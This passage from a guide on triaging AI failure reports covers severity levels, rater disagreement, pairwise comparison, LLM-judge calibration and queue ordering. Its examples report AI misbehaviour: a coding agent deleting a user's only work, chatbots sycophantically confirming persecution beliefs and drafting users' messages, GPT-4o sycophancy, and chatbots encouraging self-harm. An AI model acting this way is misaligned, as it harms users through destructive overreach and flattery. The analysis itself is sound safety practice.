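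AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for AI agents, tries to fill this gap. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

Threat maturity reflects whether attackers already use the flaw. The analysis set it at 0.97, because its attacks were demonstrations, and set mitigation at 1. In one system design, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored 6.3, which would be medium on the CVSS bands. The averaging causes most of this drop. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agentic risk would score less than 5. Threat maturity and mitigation also mix likelihood into the score, so it can rise when attackers start to use a flaw, even if each attack does the same damage.

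Developers of ordinary software have their own severity classes. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) describes the ones Mozilla uses for Firefox bugs. S1 bugs significantly affect users or destroy data. S2 bugs seriously impair the program and have no satisfactory workaround. S3 bugs affect something less important and have a satisfactory workaround, and S4 bugs have little or no effect.

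An AI developer could borrow the workaround test for many failures. If rephrasing a request reliably gets the right answer, a rating of S3 seems fair. The test doesn't work when the user believes a false answer, because they won't look for a workaround.

The most detailed ratings are in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that the tracker contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026. Each incident is rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for each kind's direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Thirty ratings per incident suit a research database, but a triage team with 100 new issues a day would have to make 3,000 ratings a day.

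### Levels are ranks, so averages can mislead

Severity levels show that one failure is worse than another, but not by how much. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss, and a financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, yet disagree about whether the two steps are equal. If a team averages an L1 and an L4, it assumes that all the steps between them are the same size.

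Vei and colleagues propose a score called AIH, which is meant to depend only on the order of the levels. It is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of cases against the rank of each level. But that area equals (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of levels, so AIH still depends on an average of ranks, which assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. On MIT's six-level scale, a kind of harm with half its incidents rated 1 and half rated 5 has the same AIH, 0.58, as one with every incident rated 3.

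Giudici and colleagues also used the MIT data to calculate how strongly the ratings for each kind of harm concentrate on a few levels. Environmental harm ranked first on both of their main measures. They suggest that the highest-ranked kinds may deserve closer attention, though they warn that concentration doesn't measure absolute severity. One of the measures would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating throughout, whether that rating was 1 or 5. Environmental harm scores 0.461 on it, and its AIH of 0.25 for direct harm shows that nearly all of its direct ratings were 1. It ranked first because the incidents in the database were almost uniformly mild in this respect.

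It is safer to report how many failures fall at each level. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5, so a reader can see that there are ten to look at first.

### One scale applied to five reports

The levels that Boston and colleagues use describe effects on a business process. For reports from users, the same four levels could describe effects on people:

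- L1: death, lasting injury, or a loss that ruins a person or an organisation.
- L2: serious harm that is permanent or very hard to undo.
- L3: limited harm that the user can repair.
- L4: annoyance or a few lost minutes.

Raters also need a rule for near misses. They can rate what would have happened if the user had relied on the output in the ordinary way, and mark the report as a hazard, meaning no harm has happened yet. The five reports below are invented.

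| Report | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deleted the only copy of three months of a freelancer's work. | L2 | The loss is permanent and costly, and the agent caused it directly. |
| The same command emptied another user's folder, and a backup restored it in 20 minutes. | L3 | The user could repair the damage. |
| A chatbot gave a parent ten times the safe dose of a painkiller for a baby. The parent noticed the error but kept no transcript. | L1, hazard | The dose could have killed the baby. The missing transcript lowers credibility, not severity. |
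| For three weeks, a chatbot agreed with a man that his neighbours were plotting against him. He moved out and broke off contact with his family. | L2 | The system only spoke, but the harm to a person in distress is serious and hard to undo. |
| An assistant put Chinese words into an English email. This happens in one session in 400. | L4 | The user can delete the words. The rate belongs under prevalence. |

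The two deletions have the same cause and belong in one failure cluster, so a cluster can contain several severity levels. Staff should record how many reports fall at each level, such as two at L2 and five at L3. If they gave each cluster the level of its worst report, clusters with many reports would tend to look more severe because they had more chances to include a bad case. That would bring frequency back into the severity rating.

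### Who should rate

The person who reports a failure knows how it affected them, but may be poor at judging how severe it is compared with other failures. Croft and colleagues studied 2,455 Firefox bug reports about security vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2021. More than 97 percent of the severity ratings in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, came from the person who first reported the bug. Mozilla's security team later rated the same vulnerabilities independently.

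In 74 percent of cases, the first rating was lower than the security team's. Over 94 percent of the reports already had a priority by the time the team had assessed them, and reports with mismatched ratings tended to have a lower priority. An early mistake can therefore delay a repair even if someone corrects the rating later.

Reporters with older accounts or more submitted patches were more likely to disagree with the security team about severity. Croft and colleagues suggest that experienced reporters may be busier or less cautious, or may lack specialised security knowledge. Reports that mentioned crashes or had long descriptions, often full of error logs, also matched the security team's rating less often.

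The study makes the strong assumption that the security team's rating is correct. Bugzilla's scale covers all bugs, while the team's covers only vulnerabilities, and the researchers had to convert the older labels. Experts also disagreed, with Mozilla's team rating 44 percent of the vulnerabilities higher than the US National Vulnerability Database did. That database listed eight of the bugs more than once, and five of those had different scores in different entries. One was rated medium in one entry and critical in another.

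The low first ratings may not apply to AI failures, since an angry customer has more reason to exaggerate than a Firefox programmer. The reporter should describe the consequences, and someone else should choose the severity level before the report gets a priority.

### When users like the failure

Some users who are harmed don't think anything went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Clio system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude answered stories of persecution with "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them when to send them.

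The researchers rated potential rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. They recorded the user's vulnerability separately, as a factor that makes harm more likely, and found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Keeping the two ratings separate lets analysts check whether they are related, and potential for harm did mostly rise with vulnerability.

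In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average. A team that based severity on user ratings would therefore rank some of these failures as least severe. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the high ratings might also reflect a lasting preference for letting someone else decide, and users who rate conversations may not be typical.

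### When informed raters disagree

For some failures, people who have lived with the problem notice harm that others miss. In *DisaBench*, four raters with experience of disability assessed 175 prompts. They agreed only moderately on the three severity ratings (0.43 to 0.56 on a measure similar to kappa) and somewhat more on a single harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 (0.63).

The raters used that 1-to-5 scale very differently. One rater's median was 2 and another's was 4. Yet ranking the 12 categories of harm by each person's ratings gave almost identical orders, with a correlation of 0.99. A "4" from one rater may therefore mean the same as a "2" from another. If a team splits its reports between two such raters, the reports' ranking will depend partly on who read each one.

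The rankings don't show that the raters agreed about individual failures, because they cover whole categories and are based on ratings of what a user might ask, not what a model answered. A prompt's severity had almost no relation to whether the answer was harmful. When two people judged each answer as harmful or safe, average agreement was only 0.31. Agreement was fairly high for physical harm and stereotyping, but 0.09 for answers that pitied or glorified disabled people.

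*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found a similar pattern among people choosing the better of two chatbot answers. It examined 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two paid crowd workers. The experts and the crowd chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent of them. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha estimated an 86 percent chance that at least one model would change place if there were ten. Agreement on overall rankings therefore offers little reassurance for a queue of failures, which may have hundreds of entries that engineers work on one at a time.

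### Asking which of two failures is worse

One way around the problem of strict and lenient raters is to show people two failures and ask which is worse. Someone who would give both a 2 and someone who would give both a 4 can still choose the same one. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such answers into a scale. It gives every failure a strength, and as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) writes the formula:

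chance that A is judged worse than B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has a strength of 4 and B a strength of 1, the chance that a rater judges A worse is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 percent. In practice, the team estimates the strengths from the raters' answers. If eight of ten raters say that a deleted folder is worse than an invented refund policy, the best estimate is that the folder is four times as strong. Only the ratios matter, so the team can set one failure at 1. If the refund policy is set at 1, a third failure with a strength of 2 should be judged less severe than the folder, and more severe than the refund policy, two times in three. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the answers.

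A failure's strength measures how consistently people choose it over other failures as the worse one, so a strength of 4 doesn't mean four times as much harm. Nearly everyone would say that a broken arm and a death are each worse than a bruise, so those two comparisons give very little information about how much worse a death is than a broken arm. If raters choose one failure every time, its estimated strength grows without limit, and the program needs an added constraint to keep it finite.

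Raters don't need to compare every pair, which would take 44,850 comparisons for 300 failures. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* used a dataset with 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments, or about 11 per argument. But the comparisons must link all the failures, directly or through other failures, or the program can't put them on one scale. Extended versions of the model allow ties.

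Software can make the comparisons too. In *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025), a program compared speech recordings from two people at a time and predicted whose symptoms were more severe. The Bradley-Terry model then placed everyone on one severity scale.

### Weighting raters, and what dissent may mean

Some raters are careless, and a model can give them less influence. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, give each rater a reliability, which the program estimates together with the strengths. In Bradley-Terry terms, it raises both strengths to the power of that reliability. For strengths of 4 and 1:

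| Rater's reliability | Chance of choosing the stronger failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 50%, a coin toss |

A test of this method used 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people said which of two texts was harder to read. The resulting order correlated with the texts' known reading levels at 0.34 when everyone's answers counted equally, and at up to 0.375 when answers were weighted by each person's reliability. Weighting therefore improved the correlation only slightly, and severity, unlike reading level, has no accepted answer to check a ranking against.

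The program has no answer key, so it estimates a rater's reliability from how well their choices fit the ranking that everyone's answers support. This can give less weight to the rater who knows the most. For example, *DisaBench* includes a prompt in which someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. Three raters might find a thorough list helpful, while a fourth, who has agoraphobia, recognises that it feeds the fear. If the fourth rater repeatedly disagrees with the others in this way, the program will lower that rater's weight, even on questions where that rater is right.

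Lived experience can also skew a rating. Each rater in *DisaBench* gave the highest scores to categories that matched their own disability. If a team always accepted the highest rating, its ranking of failures would therefore depend partly on who was on the panel.

A team can tell careless raters from dissenting ones by showing them some pairs twice. Someone who often reverses their choice is probably guessing, while someone who keeps giving the same unpopular answer may know something the others don't and should explain it. Screening raters can also help if it tests ability rather than agreement. The screened raters in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), for example, had passed checks of their colour vision and displays. A team should keep each rater's answers, as Jha recommends, because an average hides a split between two groups.

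### When fixed levels work better

Comparing failures ranks them but doesn't show whether any of them needs an urgent response, because the worst failure in a quiet week may still be trivial. Fixed severity levels are better when a rating has to trigger a response, or when a single report arrives and there is no time to collect comparisons. They work best with anchors, which are past failures that serve as examples of each level.

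The two methods can also give different results. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests language models as judges of conversations, ranked the judges once by how well they compared two conversations and once by how well they scored each conversation separately. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. According to the paper, comparison tests whether a judge can tell two conversations apart, while separate scoring tests whether it uses the scale correctly.

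A team can combine severity levels with pairwise comparisons by including the anchors for each level among the pairs. If raters consistently judge a new failure worse than the L3 anchors but less bad than the L2 anchors, it lies near the boundary between the two levels, and a person can decide which one to assign. Most reports only need a level. Comparisons are worth the effort for the few dozen failures that share a level and need the same engineers to fix them.

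### Calibrating an LLM judge against people

No team can rate every report by hand, so a language model will usually suggest the first level. The team should test it against people as follows:

1. Choose about 200 failures, with extra cases at the severe levels, and have at least two people rate each one blind. For harms that outsiders tend to miss, one of them should have relevant experience.
2. Give the model the same definitions, anchors and evidence, and fix the format of its answer.
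3. Compare the results level by level.
4. Adjust the instructions, then test again on failures that played no part in the adjustment.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

The third step matters most for the severe levels. Suppose people put 20 of the 200 failures at L1.

| Level chosen by people | Failures | Model chose the same level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20 | 12 |
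| L2 | 40 | 28 |
| L3 | 80 | 68 |
| L4 | 60 | 54 |

The model's severity ratings match people's ratings on 162 of 200 failures, or 81 percent, but it rates eight of the 20 worst as less severe than people do. If it rated six of those eight L2, requiring a person to check everything it rates L1 or L2 would catch 18 of the 20.

The format of the question can matter more than the choice of raters. Jha had three language models compare pairs of answers, and they reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45 percent of the pairs when he swapped the order. When he changed only the output format, one model gave the same verdict only 47 percent of the time. A model that compares failures should therefore be given each pair in both orders, and the team should treat a reversal as a tie or send the pair to a person. All three models also agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts, by roughly 4 to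 7 percentage points, so a model that seems well calibrated against a general panel may still miss what specialists would notice.

Giving the model a narrower task also helps. In *SkillVetBench*, a fixed formula calculates the CVSS score from the category chosen for each factor. A severity judge could likewise answer the six questions about harm, reversibility and so on, with fixed rules setting the level from its answers. Staff who disagree with a level could then see which answer caused it.

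If the model gives numerical scores, the team can adjust them to fit an order that people have agreed on. Xie and colleagues do this with isotonic regression, which changes the scores only as much as needed to remove contradictions with that order. Suppose people rank four failures from mildest to worst and the model scores them 2, 5, 4 and 8. The second and third scores contradict the ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 4.5. In the reading test, this raised the model's correlation with the true order only from 0.399 to 0.410 at best. The method also can't correct an order that people got wrong.

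## Ordering the queue of failures

Many failures share a severity level, and engineers can fix only a few at a time. To choose which to fix first, a team also has to weigh how common each failure is, how credible the reports of it are, and how much work it would take to fix.

### Four rules, four different orders

Suppose a company receives reports of three failures in one month. All the numbers are invented.

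| | Formatting slip | File deletion by an agent | Wrong drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,000 | 40 | 12 |
| Share of cases that users report | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Estimated occurrences | 250,000 | 200 | 240 |
| Severity weight | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Estimated harm (occurrences × weight) | 250,000 | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| Days of work to repair | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| Share of cases the repair prevents | 90% | 90% | 50% |
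| Harm avoided per day of work | 11,250 | 18,000 | 4,000 |

The estimated occurrences are the reports divided by the reporting rate. A weight of 1,000 means that the team considers one wrong dose as bad as 1,000 formatting slips. Four common rules put the three failures in four different orders:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Slip | Deletion | Dose |
| Severity level first | Dose | Deletion | Slip |
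| Severity times frequency | Slip | Dose | Deletion |
| Harm avoided per day of work | Deletion | Slip | Dose |

Ranking failures by the number of reports takes no judgement, but it treats all failures as equally bad and equally likely to be reported. Here it ranks a potentially fatal error last, partly because few people recognise a wrong dose.

Sorting by severity level protects against rare disasters. But it ranks one severe failure above any number of mild ones, so mild failures have to wait until no severe ones are left, which may never happen. It also doesn't order failures within a level.

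Ranking failures by severity times frequency lets many small harms count as much as one large one, but it requires numerical weights and ignores how much work each repair takes.

The fourth rule accounts for repair time, which can reduce the total harm. For example, failure A does 100 units of harm a week and takes four weeks to repair, while failure B does 60 a week and takes one. If engineers repair A first, the two failures do 400 + 300 = 700 units of harm before both are repaired. If they repair B first, the total is 60 + 500 = 560. Queueing theorists call this rule the cμ-rule. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* that it is optimal when the harm from each waiting job builds up at a steady rate.

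The fourth rule fails when engineers misjudge how long a repair will take, which they often do. It also favours quick jobs, so a slow but important repair can wait for months behind a stream of small ones. A team can reduce the second problem by ranking possible repairs instead of failures. Suppose a two-day change that adds a warning to answers about doses would prevent 40 percent of the harm. That avoids 240,000 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 48,000 units of harm per day of work, so the warning goes to the top of the queue even though the full repair stays at the bottom.

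The calculation treats credibility as a probability. If staff think there is a 50 percent chance that the dose reports describe a real failure, the expected harm falls to 120,000. They can multiply by 50 percent because it is an actual quantity, unlike a credibility score of 3 out of 5. The lower figure is used only to order repairs, and a severe but doubtful report still needs checking first.

### How the weights and reporting rates decide the order

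Under severity times frequency, the slip leads the dose by only 250,000 to 240,000. Small changes in the assumptions reverse that.

| Change | Slip | Deletion | Dose | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 20,000 | 240,000 | Slip |
| Weight of a wrong dose is 2,000 | 250,000 | 20,000 | 480,000 | Dose |
| Users report 4% of slips | 125,000 | 20,000 | 240,000 | Dose |
| Users report 10% of wrong doses | 250,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | Slip |

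The wrong dose ranks above the slip only if the weight is more than about 1,042. Someone who chose 1,000 because it is a round number would put the slip first without realizing that the choice had decided the order. Chance also affects the ranking, because a failure that received 12 reports in one month could easily have received 6 or 21. At a reporting rate of 5 percent, that range corresponds to about 120 to 420 wrong doses.

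A team should therefore record its weights and reporting rates next to the ranking, then vary them to see whether the order changes. File deletion ranks third in every row of the table, so its place under this rule needs no debate. The order of the other two depends on assumptions, so the team can either look for better evidence or decide openly which error it would rather make.

No formula supplies the weights. Strengths from pairwise comparisons can't serve as weights because they don't measure amounts of harm. Facebook had the same difficulty with harmful posts. In *Hard Questions* (2018), it defined total impact as the number of views multiplied by the impact per view, but admitted that it could not numerically compare, for example, terrorist propaganda with images of child abuse. It could only put harms into categories and prioritise the categories.

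### Why multiplying levels can reverse the order

Teams without numerical data often use a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk class to each combination of severity and frequency levels. Others calculate a risk priority number by scoring severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three scores. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists in advance how a process could go wrong.

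Suppose severity has four levels and frequency has five. The formatting slip scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the wrong dose scores 4 × 1 = 4. If one wrong dose is weighted as 2,000 times as harmful as one slip, wrong doses do almost twice as much total harm, yet they rank lower. The levels compress a 2,000-fold difference in severity into the numbers 1 to 4, and a roughly 1,000-fold difference in frequency into 1 to 5.

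If each level stands for ten times as much as the one below, the team should add the levels instead of multiplying them, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. A failure at level 1 on one scale and level 5 on the other then carries about the same risk as a failure at level 3 on both, since each pair adds up to 6. Multiplying the levels gives 5 for the first failure and 9 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite the similar risk. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a report on radiotherapy, warns of this distortion, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low.

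*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example in which the smaller risk is ranked higher, even though no scores are multiplied. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older version of the US military standard for system safety, both spills would arguably be "frequent". The one-ounce spill is rated negligible in severity and so medium in risk, while the ten-pound spill is rated at least marginal and so high in risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

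Equal scores can hide large differences as well. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on computer security, found that scenarios with the same score could differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, note that risk priority numbers run from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192, the product of the three, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second, so an increase in severity counts for less when the failure is rare.

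The individual scores may also be wrong before anyone multiplies them. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams list what could go wrong when staff give patients two antibiotics, then compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Seven of the incidents were missed doses, the most common type, and neither team had thought of them. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to start a list of failures from reports rather than from a meeting.

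In 2019 the American automotive industry association, AIAG, and its German counterpart replaced the risk priority number with tables that assign an action priority to each combination of scores (AIAG, 2019). The tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection (Quality Digest, 2020), so they can separate a possibly fatal failure from an annoyance even when the three scores multiply to 240 for both (10 × 8 × 3 and 3 × 8 × 10).

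In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix for reversals on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. This was a hard case because the worst infections were mostly the rarest (a correlation of −0.81). The "low" class contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix didn't put any real infection in the wrong class. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added artificial cases based on the same data. They recommend using a matrix to inform decisions but not to make them, which seems right for AI failures too. A matrix can separate urgent failures from trivial ones, but engineers shouldn't rely on it to choose between failures it ranks close together.

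### How content platforms order reports

Social media companies have more experience with long queues of user reports than AI developers do. Facebook used to review reported posts largely in the order they arrived. By 2020 it was ranking them by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm was and how likely they were to break the rules, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta, its parent company, says reviewers had previously spent most of their time on posts that users reported, many of them mild or clearly within the rules.

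Several scores quantify these factors. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes one, (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. The constant keeps a severe post from scoring close to zero just because few people are likely to see it. *QUEST* (2021), by Makhijani, Shah and colleagues at Facebook, describes a "review value" that divides the bad experiences a review would prevent by the effort of the review, much like harm avoided per day of work.

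Reddit gives its volunteer moderators more control. Their queue combines user reports with posts caught by automatic filters (*Think about it like you're a firefighter*, 2025), and each moderator can sort or filter it differently (*Towards a Better Modqueue*, 2024). That could suit a company whose security and medical specialists look for different things, but someone still has to be responsible for the reports that nobody picks.

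For AI failures, likelihood of violation corresponds to the report's credibility, and spread corresponds to how quickly occurrences are increasing. The comparison works best for deciding which reports to check first, because checking a report, like reviewing a post, may take only minutes. It works less well for repairs, because a moderator can end the harm from a post by deleting it, while a model can repeat a failure after the bad conversation is deleted.

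### Why raw counts mislead

As with the posts about scheming, a rise in reports may reflect wider use of a system rather than growing danger. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell the two apart. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for that harm) in two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

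| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Keep current measures |

If the evidence can't distinguish the trends, the result is "unclassifiable". The researchers also recommend giving up on an estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

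Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure, measured as the number of conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm, rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60 to 33 percent. The method gave a 59 percent probability to "mitigating", 32 percent to "unclassifiable" and 10 percent to "escalating".

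These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for products such as companion apps. The classes also show only the direction of change, not the amount of harm. A failure with 4 million harmful cases a year belongs near the top of a queue even if the rate is falling. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this when they advise reading the class alongside the estimates. The trend is more useful for choosing a response than for ordering the queue. If harm is growing mainly because of wider use, limiting access to a feature may help more than another change to the model.

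*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) collects data on failures of online services and converts the number of user reports about each outage into a severity score from 0 to 1. This framework warns against doing that, though the paper does it for a different purpose. Outages below the 5th percentile of report counts score 0, those above the 95th score 1, and the rest are scaled linearly between the two. If those percentiles were 10 and 510 reports, an outage with 260 would score 0.5.

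The score suits its intended use as an input to simulations of computer failures, but it partly depends on how many users are awake. On 13 July 2020, GitHub, a site where programmers store code, noticed a major failure at 4:06 UTC. No users reported it at first, because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. Reports built up as people started work, while GitHub's engineers were already recovering the service. On this scale, the formatting slip would score close to 1 and the wrong dose close to 0.

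### Emergencies, rare failures and small groups

Some reports shouldn't wait for a ranking at all. A single credible report of possible death, lasting injury or large irreversible loss should go straight to a person on call, who does three things:

1. Look for the session in the logs.
2. Contain the failure if it might be real, for example by switching off a tool or requiring the user's approval before deletions.
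3. Put the permanent repair in the queue, with a date for reviewing the temporary measure.

The report needs only enough detail for someone to check it, such as a time and an account. Suppose each check takes an hour and one alarm in 20 is real. Finding a real emergency then takes 20 hours of work, which is worthwhile if the next occurrence could kill someone. Carmakers made a similar exception even when they used risk priority numbers. According to Quality Digest, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever its risk priority number. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* likewise lists posts that could lead to harm offline, such as those about suicide, among the first to be reviewed.

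An emergency route stops working if staff send everything through it. As Krisper points out, a priority rating is useless once every risk has a high one. The team should record how many alarms turn out to be severe, and tighten the rule for using the route if the on-call person can no longer keep up.

Teams also need spare time to handle emergencies. In a simulated example from Makhijani and colleagues, a change in reviewers' duties raised the share of time they were busy from 96.4 to 99.6 percent, and the average wait rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. Engineers whose whole week is filled with ranked repairs will also be slow to respond to anything new.

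A team should reserve part of its remaining capacity for failures that would never reach the top of a ranking by total harm. Suppose a failure spoils one in ten of the 20,000 daily conversations in a small language, and an equally severe one spoils one in 1,000 of 20 million daily conversations in English. The English failure ranks first because it happens 20,000 times a day, compared with 2,000 for the other, even though conversations in the small language are 100 times as likely to be spoiled. A team might keep a tenth of its repair time for failures with a high rate in some group, and another tenth for severe but rare ones.

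Without a reserve, such work tends to depend on leftover capacity. Meta has a second queue for posts it may have wrongly judged to break its rules. According to a case record in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, predicted reach helps determine a post's place in that queue, and reviewers look at the queue only if they have capacity. Posts expected to reach few people are presumably less likely to be reviewed again.

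### Coordinated and duplicated reports

If reports affect the order, some people will try to manipulate it. A rival's supporters could flood a company with complaints about a harmless behaviour, or users who dislike a safety rule could report every refusal as a failure. If a public issue tracker sorts by votes, groups could also bury reports by voting them down. *DimensionRank* (2020) describes a similar tactic on Reddit, called "brigading", in which outsiders vote down a community's posts until its members no longer see them.

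Most reporters are probably honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that on the question site Yahoo Answers, the number of abuse reports each user made closely matched the number that human inspectors upheld. This evidence is old and comes from a different kind of site, where users had no product to attack. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) reported some "false flaggers", who were recognizable by their stereotyped stories, wordplay and joke names. Such clues are less useful now that a language model can write many plausible complaints.

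A developer has better defences than judging the style:

- Count accounts instead of messages, and limit how much new accounts can affect the order.
- Match reports to logged sessions, and give extra weight only to those that match.
- Base prevalence on random samples of conversations, which a flood of complaints doesn't change.
- Hold a sudden burst of similar reports for a quick check instead of deleting it.

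The last point matters because a real fault can prompt many similar complaints, which can look like a coordinated campaign. A filter that removed similar messages could have hidden many of the complaints about GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Re-ranking as evidence arrives

A ranking is only as good as the evidence on the day someone made it, so each entry should have a date, the figures behind it and the reason for any change. The record for the wrong dose might look like this:

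| Date | New evidence | Estimated cases | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 12 reports; assumed reporting rate of 5% | 240 | 240,000 |
| 5 March | Logs confirm only 9 of the reports | 180 | 180,000 |
| 9 March | A search of medical conversations suggests a reporting rate of 2% | 450 | 450,000 |

The dose failure drops further behind the slip in the ranking on 5 March, then moves well ahead of it on 9 March. If the team had made the order final at its 3 March meeting, the slip would still be first. A team should therefore re-rank the queue when new evidence arrives, and review failures with no new evidence every week.

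Sometimes it is better to wait for evidence before using scarce review time. Gocmen and colleagues show this with a reviewer who can handle one post per period, when one text post and one video arrive each period. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in total. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, after which half of the videos do no more harm and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods, for an average total of 15. Under the usual rules, the reviewer therefore always reviews the new video, and every text does its 10 units of harm. If the reviewer waits one period, they can see which videos are still harmful, review only those, and use the time saved to review half of the texts. Every video then does 3 units of harm and half of the texts do 10, for an average of 8 per period instead of 10.

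A practical version of this idea ranks posts by the probability that they break the rules, multiplied by the sum of their recent views and a capped prediction of future views. In simulations with real view counts from YouTube and invented probabilities of rule-breaking, this ranking needed 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours than existing methods to prevent the same harm. Nobody has shown that it works as well on a live platform.

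The emergency route has to come first because some failures, such as a deleted archive or a fatal dose, could do all their damage at once. Waiting is a bad policy for those failures, although it makes sense for a post, which will get most of its views later.

### Testing the ranking

Before trusting its ranking, a team can test it with known cases. Staff take 20 severe failures from the past, rewrite them as ordinary user reports and send them through the normal channels, with a hidden label so that nobody wastes days on a repair. They then count how many reach the top 50 within a day. If 17 do, the estimated success rate is 85 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 62 and 97 percent. Staff learn the most from the three that missed, because they can see whether a filter dropped them, a model rated them too low or they were merged with a minor failure. Some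 of the test reports should be short, badly written or in another language, since a ranking that works only on well-written reports will miss many real failures.

The team should also audit the bottom of the queue. Suppose it has 600 low-priority failures, and experienced staff reread a random 100 without seeing the scores. If two of those belonged near the top, the 600 probably include about 12 such mistakes and could include as many as 40.

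Replaying past data can show how a different ranking rule would have performed. The QUEST simulator reruns old review jobs, whose correct labels Facebook already knows, under changed settings. An AI developer could rank last year's failures under several rules, using only the evidence available each week. It could then compare how much harm would have occurred under each rule while failures waited for repair. The comparison will be biased towards failures the company eventually found, because the others aren't in the data.

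To find failures missing from the queue, staff have to sample outside it. Facebook (2019) estimated how much harmful content people saw by sampling views, so a post's chance of entering the sample was proportional to its views. This caught posts that nobody had reported or detected, and posts that reviewers had reached too late or misjudged. A random sample of conversations catches common AI failures in the same way. If a serious failure keeps appearing in the sample but not in the queue, changing the ranking weights won't help, because the fault lies in how the company collects reports and searches its logs.

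## From a ranked failure to a fix, a test and a reply

Before fixing a top-ranked failure, the team has to find out which part of the system causes it. Engineers can usually narrow this down by replaying the logged request and changing one thing at a time.

| What the engineers change | Likely owner if the failure stops | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Use an earlier model | Model training | New training data or rewards |
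| Remove lines from the system prompt | Whoever writes that prompt | Reword or delete the line |
| Use an earlier version of the product | Product code | Correct the code or restore the old version |
| Send the request to different servers | Serving | Undo the change or reroute requests |
| Leave out the deployer's prompt, documents and tools | Deployer | The deployer changes them |

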